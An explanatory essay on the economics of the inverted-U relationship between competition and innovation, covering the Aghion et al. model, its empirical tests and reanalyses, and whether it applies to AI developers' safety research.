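# Competition and innovation: the inverted-U and whether it applies to AI safety research

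## What does the inverted-U claim say, and what counts as safety research?

The inverted-U hypothesis in economics is that firms innovate little when competition between them is weak, more as it strengthens, and less again once it becomes fierce. Innovation here means developing new products and cheaper ways to make existing ones. A graph with competition along the bottom and innovation up the side would look like an upside-down U. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), the best-known version, found the curve in the patents of British firms and built a model to explain it.

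The hypothesis is relevant to AI because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, compete with one another and also research how to keep those models from causing harm. Stronger competition among them might increase that research, reduce it, or increase it up to a point and then reduce it. Economists developed the inverted-U for inventions that raise a firm's profit, and it may not apply to research whose benefits go largely to people outside the firm.

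### Two rival firms

Suppose two firms make washing machines of the same quality at the same cost. Neither cuts prices much, and each earns $45 million a year. A firm that invented a better machine would earn $100 million a year until the other caught up, so the invention is worth an extra $55 million a year. Then shops start to list the two brands side by side, a price war follows, and each firm's profit drops to $10 million. The better machine would still bring in $100 million, so inventing it is now worth an extra $90 million a year. Both firms have more reason to try because staying level has become much less profitable. Economists call this the escape-competition effect.

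Now suppose one firm is already ahead and the other earns nothing. If the laggard catches up, it will earn $45 million where competition between level firms is mild and $10 million where it is fierce. The same price war that spurred level firms to innovate therefore weakens the laggard's incentive to do so, which is known as the Schumpeterian effect.

In both cases, the incentive to innovate depends on incremental profit, which is profit after an innovation minus profit before it. Competition can reduce either profit, and its effect on innovation depends on which it reduces more. Aghion and colleagues derive the inverted U by adding that level firms are common where competition is weak and laggards are common where it is strong. More competition therefore tends to increase innovation when competition is weak and reduce it when competition is already strong.

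### The older dispute

Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), attacked the textbook ideal of many small firms selling at cost. Firms have to pay for research up front, so they will do it only if they expect some period of profit afterwards. Schumpeter also thought that big firms were better placed to do research. He wrote that the first thing a modern company does, once it can afford to, is set up a research department whose members depend for their living on finding improvements. But he thought that, outside public utilities, a single seller could hold its position for decades only by not behaving like a monopolist.

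In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow replied that a cost-saving invention is worth less to a monopolist than to an inventor who sells it to a competitive industry, because the monopolist already earns a profit without it. As a made-up example, suppose the number of units buyers want is 100 minus the price in dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist does best to charge $80, selling 20 units and earning $400. If an invention cuts the cost to $50, the monopolist lowers its price to $75, sells 25 units and earns $625, so the invention is worth $225 to it. In a competitive industry, the price is $60, firms sell 40 units in total, and nobody makes a profit. An outside inventor can charge those firms the full $10 saving on each unit as a royalty and collect $400.

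The monopolist gains less partly because it sells fewer units, so it saves less in total, and partly because it must subtract the $400 it was already earning. With a very large invention, only the second reason applies. If the cost fell to $10, the outside inventor would earn $2,025 and the monopolist would gain $1,625, a difference equal to the monopolist's old profit. Economists later named this the replacement effect because the monopolist's new profit partly replaces its old profit.

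Arrow's result depends on his explicit assumption that only the monopolist can invent, because barriers keep everyone else out. He classed a temporary monopoly that newcomers could challenge as closer to competition. He also conceded to Schumpeter's side that a monopolist may have better appropriability, meaning it captures more of the gains from its own research.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped this assumption in 1982. As Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) describe their argument in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, an incumbent monopolist faces a possible entrant, and whichever of them innovates keeps the other from using the invention. In the earlier example, the cheaper method cuts the cost to $50. If the rival gets it, the incumbent has to share the market with a firm whose costs are lower. If each firm then picks its output taking the other's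 as given, the price settles at $70, the rival earns $400 and the incumbent earns $100. The incumbent would earn $625 if it got the method itself, so it would pay up to $525 for an invention that is worth $400 to the rival. This is called the efficiency effect, a slightly misleading name, because "efficiency" here refers to the firms' joint profit, which is higher with one monopolist ($625) than with two competitors ($500).

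So the same firm values the same invention at $225 when nobody else can get it and at $525 when a rival can. I doubt this is a contradiction between Arrow and his critics.

They assume different things about who else can invent. The efficiency effect also has limits. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) classes Gilbert and Newbery's model as deterministic, meaning that research involves no luck and even the smallest lead lets a firm keep its rival out permanently. Real research is less certain, and an incumbent has less reason to pay for it if it might still lose.

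Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argues that Arrow and Schumpeter are compatible. Arrow's point is that a firm with few sales before an innovation has more to gain from it, while Schumpeter's is that rapid imitation can wipe out the profit afterwards. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, found a similar division in the theoretical literature. More competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the innovator gets exclusive rights, and generally weakens it when the rights are not exclusive.

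### The first curve and the straight lines

Early statistical studies mostly compared industries at a single moment, fitted a straight line, and found less innovation where competition was stronger. Aghion and colleagues credit F. M. Scherer with finding the first inverted U. They write that his 1967 study of Fortune 500 firms found that innovation rose with competition and then fell. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe his result as one about firm size instead of competition, with patenting rising more slowly among the largest firms. Scott and Scott (2014), in *Innovation Rivalry*, note that Scherer himself found a smaller effect of market structure once he allowed for technological opportunity, or how much there was to discover in each field. If industries with more to discover also tend to be moderately concentrated, the data will show an inverted U that competition did not cause.

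Later work followed the same firms over many years and again found a linear effect of competition on innovation, this time positive. Aghion and colleagues cite two such studies, one by Stephen Nickell in 1996 and one by Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen in 1999. The 1999 study drew on a survey in which experts identified more than 4,000 important British innovations since the Second World War. As Griffith and Van Reenen describe it, industries that opened up to imports or became less concentrated went on to innovate more. Yet within an industry, firms with large market shares innovated more than the others, and innovating added more to their stock market value. Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen took this second finding as support for Gilbert and Newbery.

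A straight line fitted to an inverted U can still slope upwards, because it gives an average slope, which can be positive even if the last stretch of the curve falls. Aghion and colleagues report that a straight line through their own data would have sloped upwards too.

### What "competition" measures

Product market competition means how strongly rivalry limits the profit firms earn from their products. The usual measure is one minus the Lerner index, which is price minus cost as a share of price. A firm that sells for $100 what costs it $90 has a Lerner index of 0.1, so the measure is 0.9. A value of 1 means firms sell at cost. Aghion and colleagues estimate the Lerner index from company accounts, as operating profit less the cost of capital, divided by sales, and average it over the firms in an industry. They prefer this measure to market shares because shares depend on how the market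 is defined, and many British firms sell abroad.

A weakness of the measure is that margins are partly a result of innovation. A firm with a successful new product can charge more for it, and the industry then looks less competitive.

None of this measures the number of firms, whereas arguments about competition in AI are usually about the number of developers. The number of firms doesn't determine how strongly they compete. Two firms with identical products and costs can undercut each other until neither makes a profit, or they can collude and split a monopolist's earnings. In Aghion and colleagues' model, every industry has two firms, and competition varies with how far they can collude. Many sellers may also compete only weakly if customers find it hard to switch.

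The number of firms can fall as competition intensifies. Griffith and Van Reenen describe models in which buyers come to see rival products as closer substitutes, so margins fall and the market can support fewer firms. Shapiro complains that different papers in this literature use "more competition" to mean closer substitutes, faster imitation or lower concentration, and that policymakers then hear a single message about all three. A merger between two developers would directly reduce the number of firms, but the inverted-U is a claim about margins, and the merger's effect on those is a separate question.

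### Safety research and safety effort

Arrow defined invention broadly, as the production of knowledge. Safety research fits that definition because it produces knowledge or methods for making AI systems less likely to cause harm, such as a technique for detecting whether a model is concealing what it can do. Capability research, by contrast, aims to make models able to do more.

Safety effort is everything else a developer does for safety, such as testing, security, staffing and delaying releases. Devising a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon is research, while running that test on each new model is effort. The rough distinction is whether a rival who learned the result could use it. A detection technique would work on the rival's models too, whereas delaying one company's product by a month makes only that product safer.

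The distinction matters because the theory of innovation is about knowledge, which is costly to produce and cheap to copy. It explains much less about how long a company will hold back a finished model while its competitors are selling theirs.

Research aimed at reducing harm may not follow the usual curve either. Scott and Scott found a U-shaped relationship between concentration and the research that American manufacturers did to cut toxic emissions from their products. Research was highest in the least and the most concentrated industries and lowest in between, although a more flexible version of their test found both a U and an inverted U in different ranges of the same data. They measured concentration rather than margins, and emissions are very different from AI, so the result is more a reason for caution about applying the inverted U to AI safety research than a prediction of what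 the relationship would be there.

### Level and share

"More safety research" can mean a higher level of spending or a larger share of the research budget. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on research, $10 million of it on safety. Two years later it spends $400 million, $20 million of it on safety. Safety spending has doubled, but its share of the research budget has fallen from 10% to 5%.

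| | First year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| All research | $100 million | $400 million |
| Safety research | $10 million | $20 million |
| Safety share | 10% | 5% |

The inverted-U is a claim about the level of innovation. Aghion and colleagues count patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them, and don't measure what fraction of a firm's work they represent. For someone who wants a particular safety problem solved, the level is probably the right measure, since a proof or a method doesn't get worse when other companies or teams grow. But if each advance in capability brings new hazards that need new research, $20 million may buy less protection in a later year than $10 million did earlier. In that case, safety's share of the firm's work is the better measure.

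Competition can also affect one developer's research differently from the whole industry's. In Scott and Scott's theory, when rivals respond to each other's research, each firm may do less as the number of competitors grows, while the total still rises. For example, three developers spending $20 million each on safety research would spend $60 million in total, while six spending $12 million each would spend $72 million, though some of that larger sum may pay for the same discovery twice.

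## How does the model produce a peak at intermediate competition?

The washing-machine example showed why competition encourages level firms to innovate and discourages laggards. The peak also depends on how much research each firm does in response to competition, and on how much of the time an industry's two firms are level. Aghion and colleagues derive both from a few assumptions about profits and the cost of research.

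### The two firms

The model economy has many industries, each with two firms. Buyers spend the same fixed amount, set to 1, in every industry. The two firms make identical products, so they can differ only in cost. Each innovation divides a firm's unit cost by the same factor, and a firm can be at most one innovation ahead of its rival.

A firm that is ahead sets its price at the laggard's cost and takes the whole market, so the laggard earns nothing. If an innovation halves costs, the leader sells at twice its own cost and keeps half of what buyers spend, so its profit, π₁, is 0.5.

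Aghion and colleagues set a level firm's profit at (1 − Δ)π₁, where π₁ is the leader's profit and Δ is the strength of competition. Δ runs from 1/2, where two level firms collude fully and earn π₁/2 each, to 1, where they don't collude and earn nothing. Firms collude only when they are level, so Δ has no effect on the leader's profit. A level firm that innovates moves ahead and raises its profit from (1 − Δ)π₁ to π₁, so its incremental profit is Δπ₁.

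Innovations arrive at random, at an average rate n that the firm chooses. At a rate of 0.5 a year, the average wait for an innovation is two years. Research at rate n costs n²/2 a year, so a firm that wants to halve its average wait has to spend four times as much a year. The laggard can also catch up by copying, at rate h, so its total rate of catching up is n + h.

The leader does no research because another innovation would cost it money without raising its profit. The model assumes that if the leader innovated again, the laggard would immediately learn the leader's previous method, and the gap would still be one step.

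| Position | Yearly profit before research costs | Research | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | π₁ | none | The laggard catches up, at rate n₋₁ + h |
| Laggard | 0 | n₋₁ | It catches up, at rate n₋₁ + h |
| Level firm | (1 − Δ)π₁ | n₀ | Either firm moves ahead, each at rate n₀ |

### What each position is worth

A firm decides how much research to do by comparing the value of its present position with the value of the next one. Let V₁, V₀ and V₋₁ be the values of being the leader, level and the laggard. Each value is the total profit a firm can expect from then on, with later profits discounted at the interest rate r. A position worth V has to return rV a year. This return is profit minus research costs, plus the expected change in value, positive or negative, from moving to another position.

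For the leader:

rV₁ = π₁ − (n₋₁ + h)(V₁ − V₀)

The leader earns π₁, but the laggard may catch up, and the leader would then lose the difference between leading and being level.

For the laggard:

rV₋₁ = (n₋₁ + h)(V₀ − V₋₁) − n₋₁²/2

The laggard has no profit, so its return is the chance of drawing level minus what it spends on research.

For a level firm:

rV₀ = (1 − Δ)π₁ + n₀(V₁ − V₀) − n₀′(V₀ − V₋₁) − n₀²/2

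A level firm earns the profit that competition leaves it and may move ahead. Its rival, which does research at rate n₀′, may move ahead instead and make it the laggard. The two firms are in the same situation, so in equilibrium they do research at the same rate, and n₀′ equals n₀.

Each firm raises its research rate, n, until a little more research would cost as much as it brings in. When research costs n²/2, a small increase in the rate costs n per unit, so each firm's rate equals the value it would gain from moving up one step. A level firm chooses n₀ = V₁ − V₀, and a laggard chooses n₋₁ = V₀ − V₋₁.

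### How much research each firm does

Substituting these choices into the value equations removes the V's. Aghion and colleagues set the interest rate to zero to keep the algebra short, and report that simulations with other rates gave the same results. For level firms, subtracting the equation for V₀ from the one for V₁ leaves

n₀²/2 + hn₀ = Δπ₁

The laggard's research drops out. It reduces the value of leading, because a leader may be caught, and it reduces the value of being level by the same amount, because a firm that falls behind loses V₀ − V₋₁, which is n₋₁. Only free copying is left to shorten the reward for moving ahead. Solving for n₀ gives

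n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h

When competition (Δ) rises, neck-and-neck firms do more research (n₀), which is the escape-competition effect. A higher copying rate lowers n₀, because a lead is worth less when the rival is more likely to copy it.

The same steps for the laggard give

n₋₁²/2 + (h + n₀)n₋₁ = (1 − Δ)π₁ + n₀²/2

On the right is what the laggard gains by catching up: the profit of a level firm, plus n₀²/2, which is the value of a chance at the lead after paying for the research. The n₀ on the left represents the risk that the rival soon pulls ahead again. The solution is

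n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀

A laggard's research falls as competition rises, which is the Schumpeterian effect. The washing-machine example gave one reason, that catching up brings a smaller profit. The equation includes another, that a laggard which draws level in a competitive industry faces a rival doing more research, so it is likely to fall behind again sooner. These effects are partly offset because competition makes the lead worth more relative to being level, and a laggard has to draw level before it can take the lead. The prospect of taking the lead is why laggards still do some research when Δ is 1, even though catching up then brings no immediate profit.

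### How often the firms are level

Competition therefore raises research in a neck-and-neck industry and lowers it in a leader–laggard industry. Its effect on the whole economy depends on how many industries are in each state, which competition also changes.

An industry stops being neck-and-neck when either of its firms innovates, which happens at rate 2n₀. It becomes neck-and-neck again when the laggard catches up, at rate n₋₁ + h. After a long time, as many industries leave each state as enter it, so the share of industries that are level settles at

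(n₋₁ + h)/(2n₀ + n₋₁ + h)

Any single industry will also be level for that share of the time. Adding up the innovations from both kinds of industry gives the total flow:

I = 4n₀(n₋₁ + h)/(2n₀ + n₋₁ + h)

The formula is easier to understand as a cycle. An industry stays level for 1/(2n₀) years on average, then has a leader and a laggard for an average of 1/(n₋₁ + h) years, and then becomes level again. Each cycle contains two steps, as one firm moves ahead and its rival then catches up. The flow of innovation is two divided by the average length of a cycle, so it is highest where the cycle is shortest.

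Half of the steps counted in I are laggards catching up, sometimes by free copying, and these steps don't advance the industry's best technology. Counting only the steps that do would halve I at every level of competition without changing the shape of the curve.

More competition leads level firms to do more research, which shortens the level part of the cycle, and laggards to do less, which lengthens the part with a laggard. Firms therefore spend a smaller share of their time level, which is the composition effect. As this share falls, the extra research by level firms counts for less and the research that laggards give up counts for more.

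### A worked example

Suppose an innovation halves costs, so that π₁ is 0.5, and the copying rate is 0.3 a year. The formulas then give these values at full collusion, at the peak and with no collusion.

| | Δ = 0.5 | Δ ≈ 0.725 | Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of each level firm | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Research by each level firm, n₀ | 0.468 | 0.603 | 0.744 |
| Research by a laggard, n₋₁ | 0.376 | 0.303 | 0.238 |
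| Average years level | 1.07 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Average years with a laggard | 1.48 | 1.66 | 1.86 |
| Share of time level | 42% | 33% | 27% |
| Innovations per year, I | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.790 |

As competition increases from full collusion to the peak, the time the firms spend level in each cycle falls by 0.24 years and the time one firm spends behind rises by 0.18 years, so the cycle gets shorter. From the peak to no collusion, the time spent level falls by only another 0.16 years and the time with one firm behind rises by another 0.20, so the cycle gets longer.

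The curve is very shallow. From full collusion to no collusion, each level firm's research rises by 59% and each laggard's falls by 37%, but the total flow of innovation at the peak is only 2.4% higher than under full collusion and 1.7% higher than with no collusion. A government that chose the ideal strength of competition for these industries would get hardly more innovation than one that chose at random.

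Nobody can observe Δ directly, so Aghion and colleagues prove that the usual measure of competition, one minus the average Lerner index, always rises with Δ in their model. A curve that peaks when plotted against Δ therefore also peaks when plotted against the measure. In the worked example, the measure goes from 0.65 under full collusion to 0.74 at the peak and 0.82 with no collusion. It doesn't reach 1 because leaders keep a wide margin however hard level firms compete. The British industries in the 2005 study had values between 0.87 and 0.99, so the example probably assumes much larger innovations than are typical, and its numbers are only illustrative.

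### Where the peak falls

The position of the peak follows from the laggard's formula. Write a for n₋₁ + h, the rate at which a laggard catches up, and B for h² + 2π₁, which doesn't depend on competition. The formula then rearranges to

a² + 2n₀a = B

Using this to eliminate n₀ from the flow of innovation gives

I = 2a − 2a³/B

As competition rises, a falls. The flow is highest where its slope, 2 − 6a²/B, is zero, so a = √(B/3). Putting that back into the equation for B shows that n₀ has the same value:

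n₀ = √((h² + 2π₁)/3)

At the peak, a laggard catches up at exactly the rate at which each level firm innovates. There are two level firms and only one laggard, so an industry leaves the level state twice as fast as it returns and is level one third of the time. This holds for any h and π₁ that produce a peak. In the model, more competition therefore increases innovation as long as industries are level more than a third of the time, and reduces it once they are level less than that.

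### Curves that only rise or only fall

The peak may lie outside the possible range of competition. Δ can't exceed 1, and it can't fall below 1/2 because two colluding firms can't share more than a leader's profit. More competition always reduces innovation if industries are level less than a third of the time even under full collusion, and always increases it if they are level more than a third of the time even without collusion.

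The copying rate decides which of these happens. The next table keeps π₁ at 0.5 and changes only h.

| Copying rate, h | I at full collusion | I with no collusion | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.758 | 0.686 | Falls throughout |
| 0.3 | 0.785 | 0.790 | Rises to 0.804, then falls |
| 0.6 | 0.752 | 0.888 | Rises throughout |

Without copying, a laggard can catch up only through its own research, and gaps last so long that industries are level 27% of the time even when level firms collude fully. With a copying rate of 0.6, laggards catch up quickly whether or not they do research, and industries are level 39% of the time even when no firms collude.

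Aghion and colleagues state the condition for an inverted U algebraically, as limits on the ratio h/√π₁, where h is the copying rate. Solved numerically, the limits are about 0.195 and 0.66. The curve only falls if the ratio is below 0.195 and only rises if it is above 0.66. When π₁ is 0.5, an inverted U requires a copying rate between roughly 0.14 and 0.47.

The same calculation shows that the curve must be shallow. Its proportions depend only on the ratio h/√π₁, because doubling h and quadrupling π₁ doubles every rate in the model. Across all the ratios that produce an inverted U, innovation peaks at no more than about 10% above its level at full collusion, then falls by no more than about 6% from the peak. The curve that Aghion and colleagues fitted to British patents is far steeper. The model can explain why a peak exists, but not one that large if h and π₁ are the same in every industry.

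Modelling copying differently gives the same three shapes. In *Stepwise Innovation by an Oligopoly*, Gilbert, Riis and Riis (2017) assumed that laggards pay less for their research instead of sometimes catching up for free. With two firms, innovation fell with competition when this discount was small, rose when it was large, and peaked at intermediate competition only when the discount was in between. In one of their examples with a peak, moving about a third of the way from full collusion to none raised innovation by about 5%. The theory can therefore produce an inverted U, but whether to expect one in a particular industry depends on how easily laggards there can copy.

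The copying rate, h, also moves the peak. With π₁ at 0.5, raising h from 0.2 to 0.4 moves the peak from a Δ of 0.58 to 0.88 and raises the flow of innovation there from 0.785 to 0.829. Easier copying keeps firms level more often, so competition can become stronger before the innovation lost from discouraged laggards outweighs the gains. Aghion and colleagues tested this prediction and another, that the average technology gap between firms widens as competition increases.

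### What the model leaves out

Several assumptions that simplify the algebra also affect the result. Each industry has only two firms, and no newcomer can enter. Leaders do no research, so competition can't change how hard they try to extend a lead. Competition also can't reduce a leader's profit, π₁. If it did, for instance because customers could switch to products from another industry, moving ahead would be worth less and the escape-competition effect would be weaker.

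The model also includes only one kind of research, and each success lowers costs and harms nobody. It therefore cannot represent a firm moving money between types of research, or an innovation that puts outsiders at risk. Economists have to add such harm separately. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, models two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology, where a disaster ends the game for both.

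### Larger gaps

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, published four years before the 2005 model, presents a more general one in which a firm can get any number of steps ahead. In a draft of the paper (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000), leaders do research too, because a longer lead brings more profit. A laggard still catches up in one jump, however far behind it is. The strength of competition depends on how readily buyers switch between the two firms' products. If they won't switch at all, each firm earns the same whatever its costs and neither innovates, so some competition is always better than none.

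This model has no simple formulas, so the four economists solved it by computer. They chose the size of an innovation and the cost of research to match the post-war American economy, with growth averaging 2% a year and research taking 2.5% of national income. With those values, growth kept rising as competition increased, up to the strongest competition possible. An inverted U appeared only when innovations were very large and copying was limited, and they judged such innovations far too large to fit the facts about growth and research spending.

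Varying the copying rate produced an inverted U much more often. A little copying brings firms level more often, and level firms do the most research. Unlimited copying wipes out any lead at once, so no firm has a reason to pay for one.

The 2005 model gets its peak from assumptions that the general model relaxes. It limits the leader to a one-step lead, which is a good approximation when innovations are so large that a single one gives the leader almost all the profit it could ever make. When innovations are small, leaders keep doing research, and a long wait for the laggard to catch up slows the industry's progress less. The models also represent competition differently. In the general model, a firm that is well ahead can earn more when buyers switch more readily, whereas in the 2005 model the leader's profit stays the same as competition increases.

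The general model's rising curve depends on the assumption that a laggard can make up any distance in one jump. When Aghion, Harris and colleagues changed the model so that catching up was harder for firms further behind, competition reduced growth in more cases. Level firms tried even harder to get ahead, because a lead was now safer, but industries were level less often.

Other models produce a peak for different reasons. Goettler and Gordon (2013), in *Competition and product innovation in dynamic oligopoly*, let firms enter and leave the market, and found that innovation rose and then fell as products became closer substitutes. Near the point where one firm would win the whole market, laggards had too little profit left to compete for and gave up. The model in *Competing Bandits* (2020) includes no research spending. Its inverted U arises because trying unproven options harms a firm's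 reputation.

### More than two firms

Adding a third firm is different from making two firms compete harder. Suppose all the firms in an industry are level and collude fully. With two firms, each earns half of a leader's profit, so moving ahead is worth the other half. With three, each earns a third, so moving ahead is worth two thirds. The third firm increases the incentive to innovate even though the firms collude just as much as before. It also means that when one firm moves ahead, two laggards try to catch up instead of one.

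Gilbert and colleagues extended the model to any number of firms and found that reducing collusion and adding firms can have opposite effects on innovation. They kept the profits of the 2005 model and gave laggards no help with copying. With two firms, a large reduction in collusion lowered innovation by about 10%. Adding firms while holding collusion fixed raised innovation, though each extra firm raised it by less than the one before.

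They then tried a market like the one in the 2000 draft, where the firms' products differ and buyers switch between them to some extent. The results were close to the reverse. With two firms, making the products much closer substitutes roughly quadrupled innovation. As firms were added, innovation rose and then fell, so the inverted U appeared in the number of firms. The peak came at three firms when the products were moderately close substitutes and at five when they were very close. Going from three firms to two reduced innovation by about 16% in the moderate case and 20% in the very close case.

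Gilbert and colleagues attribute the difference to incremental profit, which depends on how buyers choose between products as well as the number of sellers. They conclude that the two-firm models are a poor guide to mergers. Their simulations leave out some possible benefits of merging, such as an end to duplicated research.

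## Do industry data show the peak?

In the two-firm model, more competition can increase innovation, reduce it, or increase it and then reduce it, depending on how easily laggards copy. Only data can show which of these is usual. Aghion and colleagues found the third pattern, with a peak, in British industries, and a statistician who reworked their data twenty years later found it again. Other work on the same data found that innovation rose with competition in the early years and was unrelated to it in the later ones. Some studies of American industries find that innovation rises with competition, while others find that it falls.

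### The British study

Aghion and colleagues matched American patent records to the accounts of 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange. They included every firm whose name began with A to L, plus all the large research spenders, in 17 broad industries from 1973 to 1994. Some industries had too few firms in some years, which left 354 combinations of industry and year. For each, they compared average citation-weighted patents per firm with competition, measured as one minus the average Lerner index.

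Some industries, such as chemicals, patent heavily for reasons unrelated to competition. The preferred estimate therefore gives each industry and each year its own level of patenting, and asks whether an industry's firms patented more or less than usual when competition was stronger. With c for competition, the fitted curve is

expected patents = exp(387.46c − 204.55c² + industry effect + year effect)

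The industry and year effects move the curve up or down but leave its peak at the same value of c. The curve peaks where 387.46 − 409.10c equals zero, at a c of about 0.947, or an average margin of about 5% of sales. The median industry-year had a c of 0.95, so roughly half the observations lie on each side of the peak. Other versions of the estimate have a peak at almost the same value of c.

| Version | Coefficient on c | Coefficient on c² | Peak |
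|---|---|---|---|
| Year effects only | 152.80 | −80.99 | 0.943 |
| Industry and year effects (preferred) | 387.46 | −204.55 | 0.947 |
| Five-year averages | 819.44 | −434.43 | 0.943 |
| Preferred version with instruments | 385.13 | −204.83 | 0.940 |

The last row uses instruments because successful innovation can widen margins, so a researcher might conclude that competition had reduced innovation when the causation ran the other way. An instrument is something that changes competition but has no other effect on innovation. Aghion and colleagues used three kinds of policy change:

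- privatisations under Margaret Thatcher's government, such as that of steel in 1987
- the European Single Market programme of 1988, which removed trade barriers that had protected some industries more than others
- interventions by Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission, such as its action on brewing in 1986

They first used these policies, together with data on the same industries in France and the United States, to explain the variation in competition. They then added the unexplained part to the patent equation as a control, and the curve hardly changed. This is reassuring, but privatisation also changes who owns and runs a firm, which could affect its research even if competition stayed the same.

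Two other checks were less convincing. When Aghion and colleagues used R&D spending instead of patents, they again got an inverted U, but the coefficients were not statistically significant. British firms didn't have to report R&D before 1990, so this sample was much smaller. They also fitted a curve to each of the four most innovative industries and found "part or all" of an inverted U in each. Almost any result would fit that description, because a line that only rises or only falls is part of an inverted U.

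### Gelman's reanalysis

After two of the five economists behind the 2005 study, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, the Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman took another look at the paper. His first reaction, in the blog post *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), was that the plotted points seemed to level off rather than turn down. A quadratic curve has to turn once it flattens, so fitting one to data with diminishing returns can produce a peak that isn't there.

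Gelman changed three modelling choices. The latest version of his reanalysis, *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, which he submitted to the *Journal of Robustness Reports* in December 2025, replaces the quadratic with a hinge function, a smooth curve that joins two straight lines:

expected √patents = a + b₀(c − c₀) + (b₁ − b₀)δ log(1 + exp((c − c₀)/δ))

The lines meet at c₀, with slope b₀ on the left and b₁ on the right. The parameter δ, which Gelman set to 0.05, controls how gradual the bend is. The curve levels off if b₁ is zero and turns down only if b₁ is negative, so estimating b₁ from the data can distinguish the two shapes.

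The second change was to drop Poisson regression, a method for counts that assumes their variance equals their mean. Weighted patents aren't whole numbers, and in the British data their variance (71.1) is far larger than their mean (6.7). Ignoring that extra variation makes estimates look more precise than they are. Gelman modelled the square root of patents instead, which reduces the problem. He also used a multilevel model for the industry and year effects, which pulls the estimates for industries with little data towards the average.

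In a longer blog post, *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), Gelman first fitted a quadratic without industry or year effects. Allowing for the extra variation more than tripled the standard error on the squared term, and the curve was no longer significant. But when he added industry and year effects, the squared term was about two to four standard errors from zero, depending on the method.

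Under the hinge model's assumptions, the data then gave a probability above 99% that the slope is positive at first and negative later. The downturn therefore didn't come from using a quadratic.

Gelman still objects to an assumption he kept from the original study, that every industry has the same curve, only shifted up or down. If patents rose with competition in industries with wide margins but fell as competition increased in industries with narrow ones, a common curve would show a peak even if no single industry had one. In the longer blog post, he wrote that separate curves would not show the inverted U, and that the data are too sparse to estimate them properly. Two readers tried anyway and posted their results in the comments. One found a strong inverted U in only one industry, with wide uncertainty, and the other found nearly flat lines in most industries.

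The theory also makes it unlikely that all industries share one curve. In the two-firm model, the position of the peak depends on the copying rate, which probably differs between chemicals and textiles.

Gelman's other objections concern the data, and he did no new analysis to address them. He doubts that patents are a good measure of innovation, or margins of competition. He also notes that the study compares patents with margins in the same year, although research takes time. The five-year averages in the original study partly answer this last objection.

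Gelman's conclusions became milder as he revised the paper. The first version, from October 2025, used the logarithm of patents plus one instead of the square root and also gave a probability above 99%. But it said "we still don't buy the paper's substantive claims" and noted that the fitted curves explained very little of the variation in patents. In his list of later changes, Gelman says he shortened the discussion of measurement problems, made clear that he had not tested them, and put more emphasis on the common curve. The latest version calls its result "qualitatively similar" to the original.

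Gelman's distrust of the patent data seems to come partly from a labelling mistake. In the blog post, he was baffled that furniture makers had so many patents. He had looked up the industry codes online and apparently found the American ones. *Innovation and Competition in a Memory Process* (Correa, 2010) lists the British codes for the same data, and the industry Gelman calls furniture is actually chemicals. He was also puzzled that "electric and gas services" went from no patents to many, but that industry is a leftover category called "other manufacturing" with only 12 observations. The wrong names don't affect his curve, but they make the data look stranger than they are.

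### A break in the 1980s

The US patent office issued the British firms' patents, and in October 1982, during the period studied, the United States set up a single court for patent appeals. Correa cites Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner, who argue that the court made patents easier to get and lowered their quality. A patent from 1990 may therefore represent less innovation than one from 1975.

Correa (2012), in *Innovation and Competition*, found that the relationship changed in the early 1980s. Innovation rose with competition from 1973 to 1982, but there was no relationship from 1983 to 1994. The inverted U did not hold once he allowed for this change.

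In a 2010 discussion paper, Correa looked separately at five industries in which past patents predicted current ones, including chemicals and motor vehicles. The samples were small, with 49 observations before the break and 55 after it. In the early period, his coefficients put the peak at about 1.01, which is beyond perfect competition, so the curve rises across the whole possible range. In the later period, he found no significant relationship.

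The other industries, excluding two with very poor data, had 216 observations and no significant break. Their fitted curve was still an inverted U, with a peak at about 0.92, but the two competition terms were not jointly significant. Splitting a small sample makes any curve harder to detect, so the lack of a significant relationship is weak evidence against a peak. The early rise is harder to dismiss because it was significant despite the small sample. It suggests that the 2005 curve depends on combining two periods in which patents may have meant different things.

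### What patents and margins measure

Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation even without a change in the law. Correa cites a survey by Wesley Cohen and colleagues, which found that American manufacturers considered patents relatively unimportant for protecting their inventions and, in some industries, used them to block rivals. A firm facing tougher competition might therefore patent more without inventing more. Patent counts would also miss discoveries that firms keep secret or publish freely.

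Profit margins are also a flawed measure of competition. Accountants usually treat research as a cost, so a firm that spends more on it reports a lower profit, which can make its industry look more competitive than it is. This would bias the estimated effect of competition on innovation upward, while successful innovation would bias it downward by widening margins. Using policies as instruments for competition helps with both problems, but only if the policies affect innovation solely through competition.

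An industry average also hides the difference between level firms and laggards, on which the theory depends. In an industry of two firms, the competition measure is 0.95 whether both have a margin of 5% or one has a margin of 10% and the other has none. According to the theory, more competition would encourage research in the first case and discourage it in the second.

### American industries

American data cover far more firms but have produced contradictory results. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, studied publicly traded manufacturers and found that innovation fell slightly as competition rose. He used exchange rates, weighted by each industry's trade with each country, as an instrument for competition. A stronger dollar makes imports cheaper, so American firms face more competition regardless of what their research produces.

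Hashmi modified the two-firm model to explain why the American results differed from the British ones. If British industries are more neck-and-neck than American ones, more of their firms are trying to escape competition and fewer are laggards discouraged by it. The same model can then produce an inverted U in Britain and a falling line in the United States. He reported evidence that British industries were more neck-and-neck, but added that differences in the data might also explain the results.

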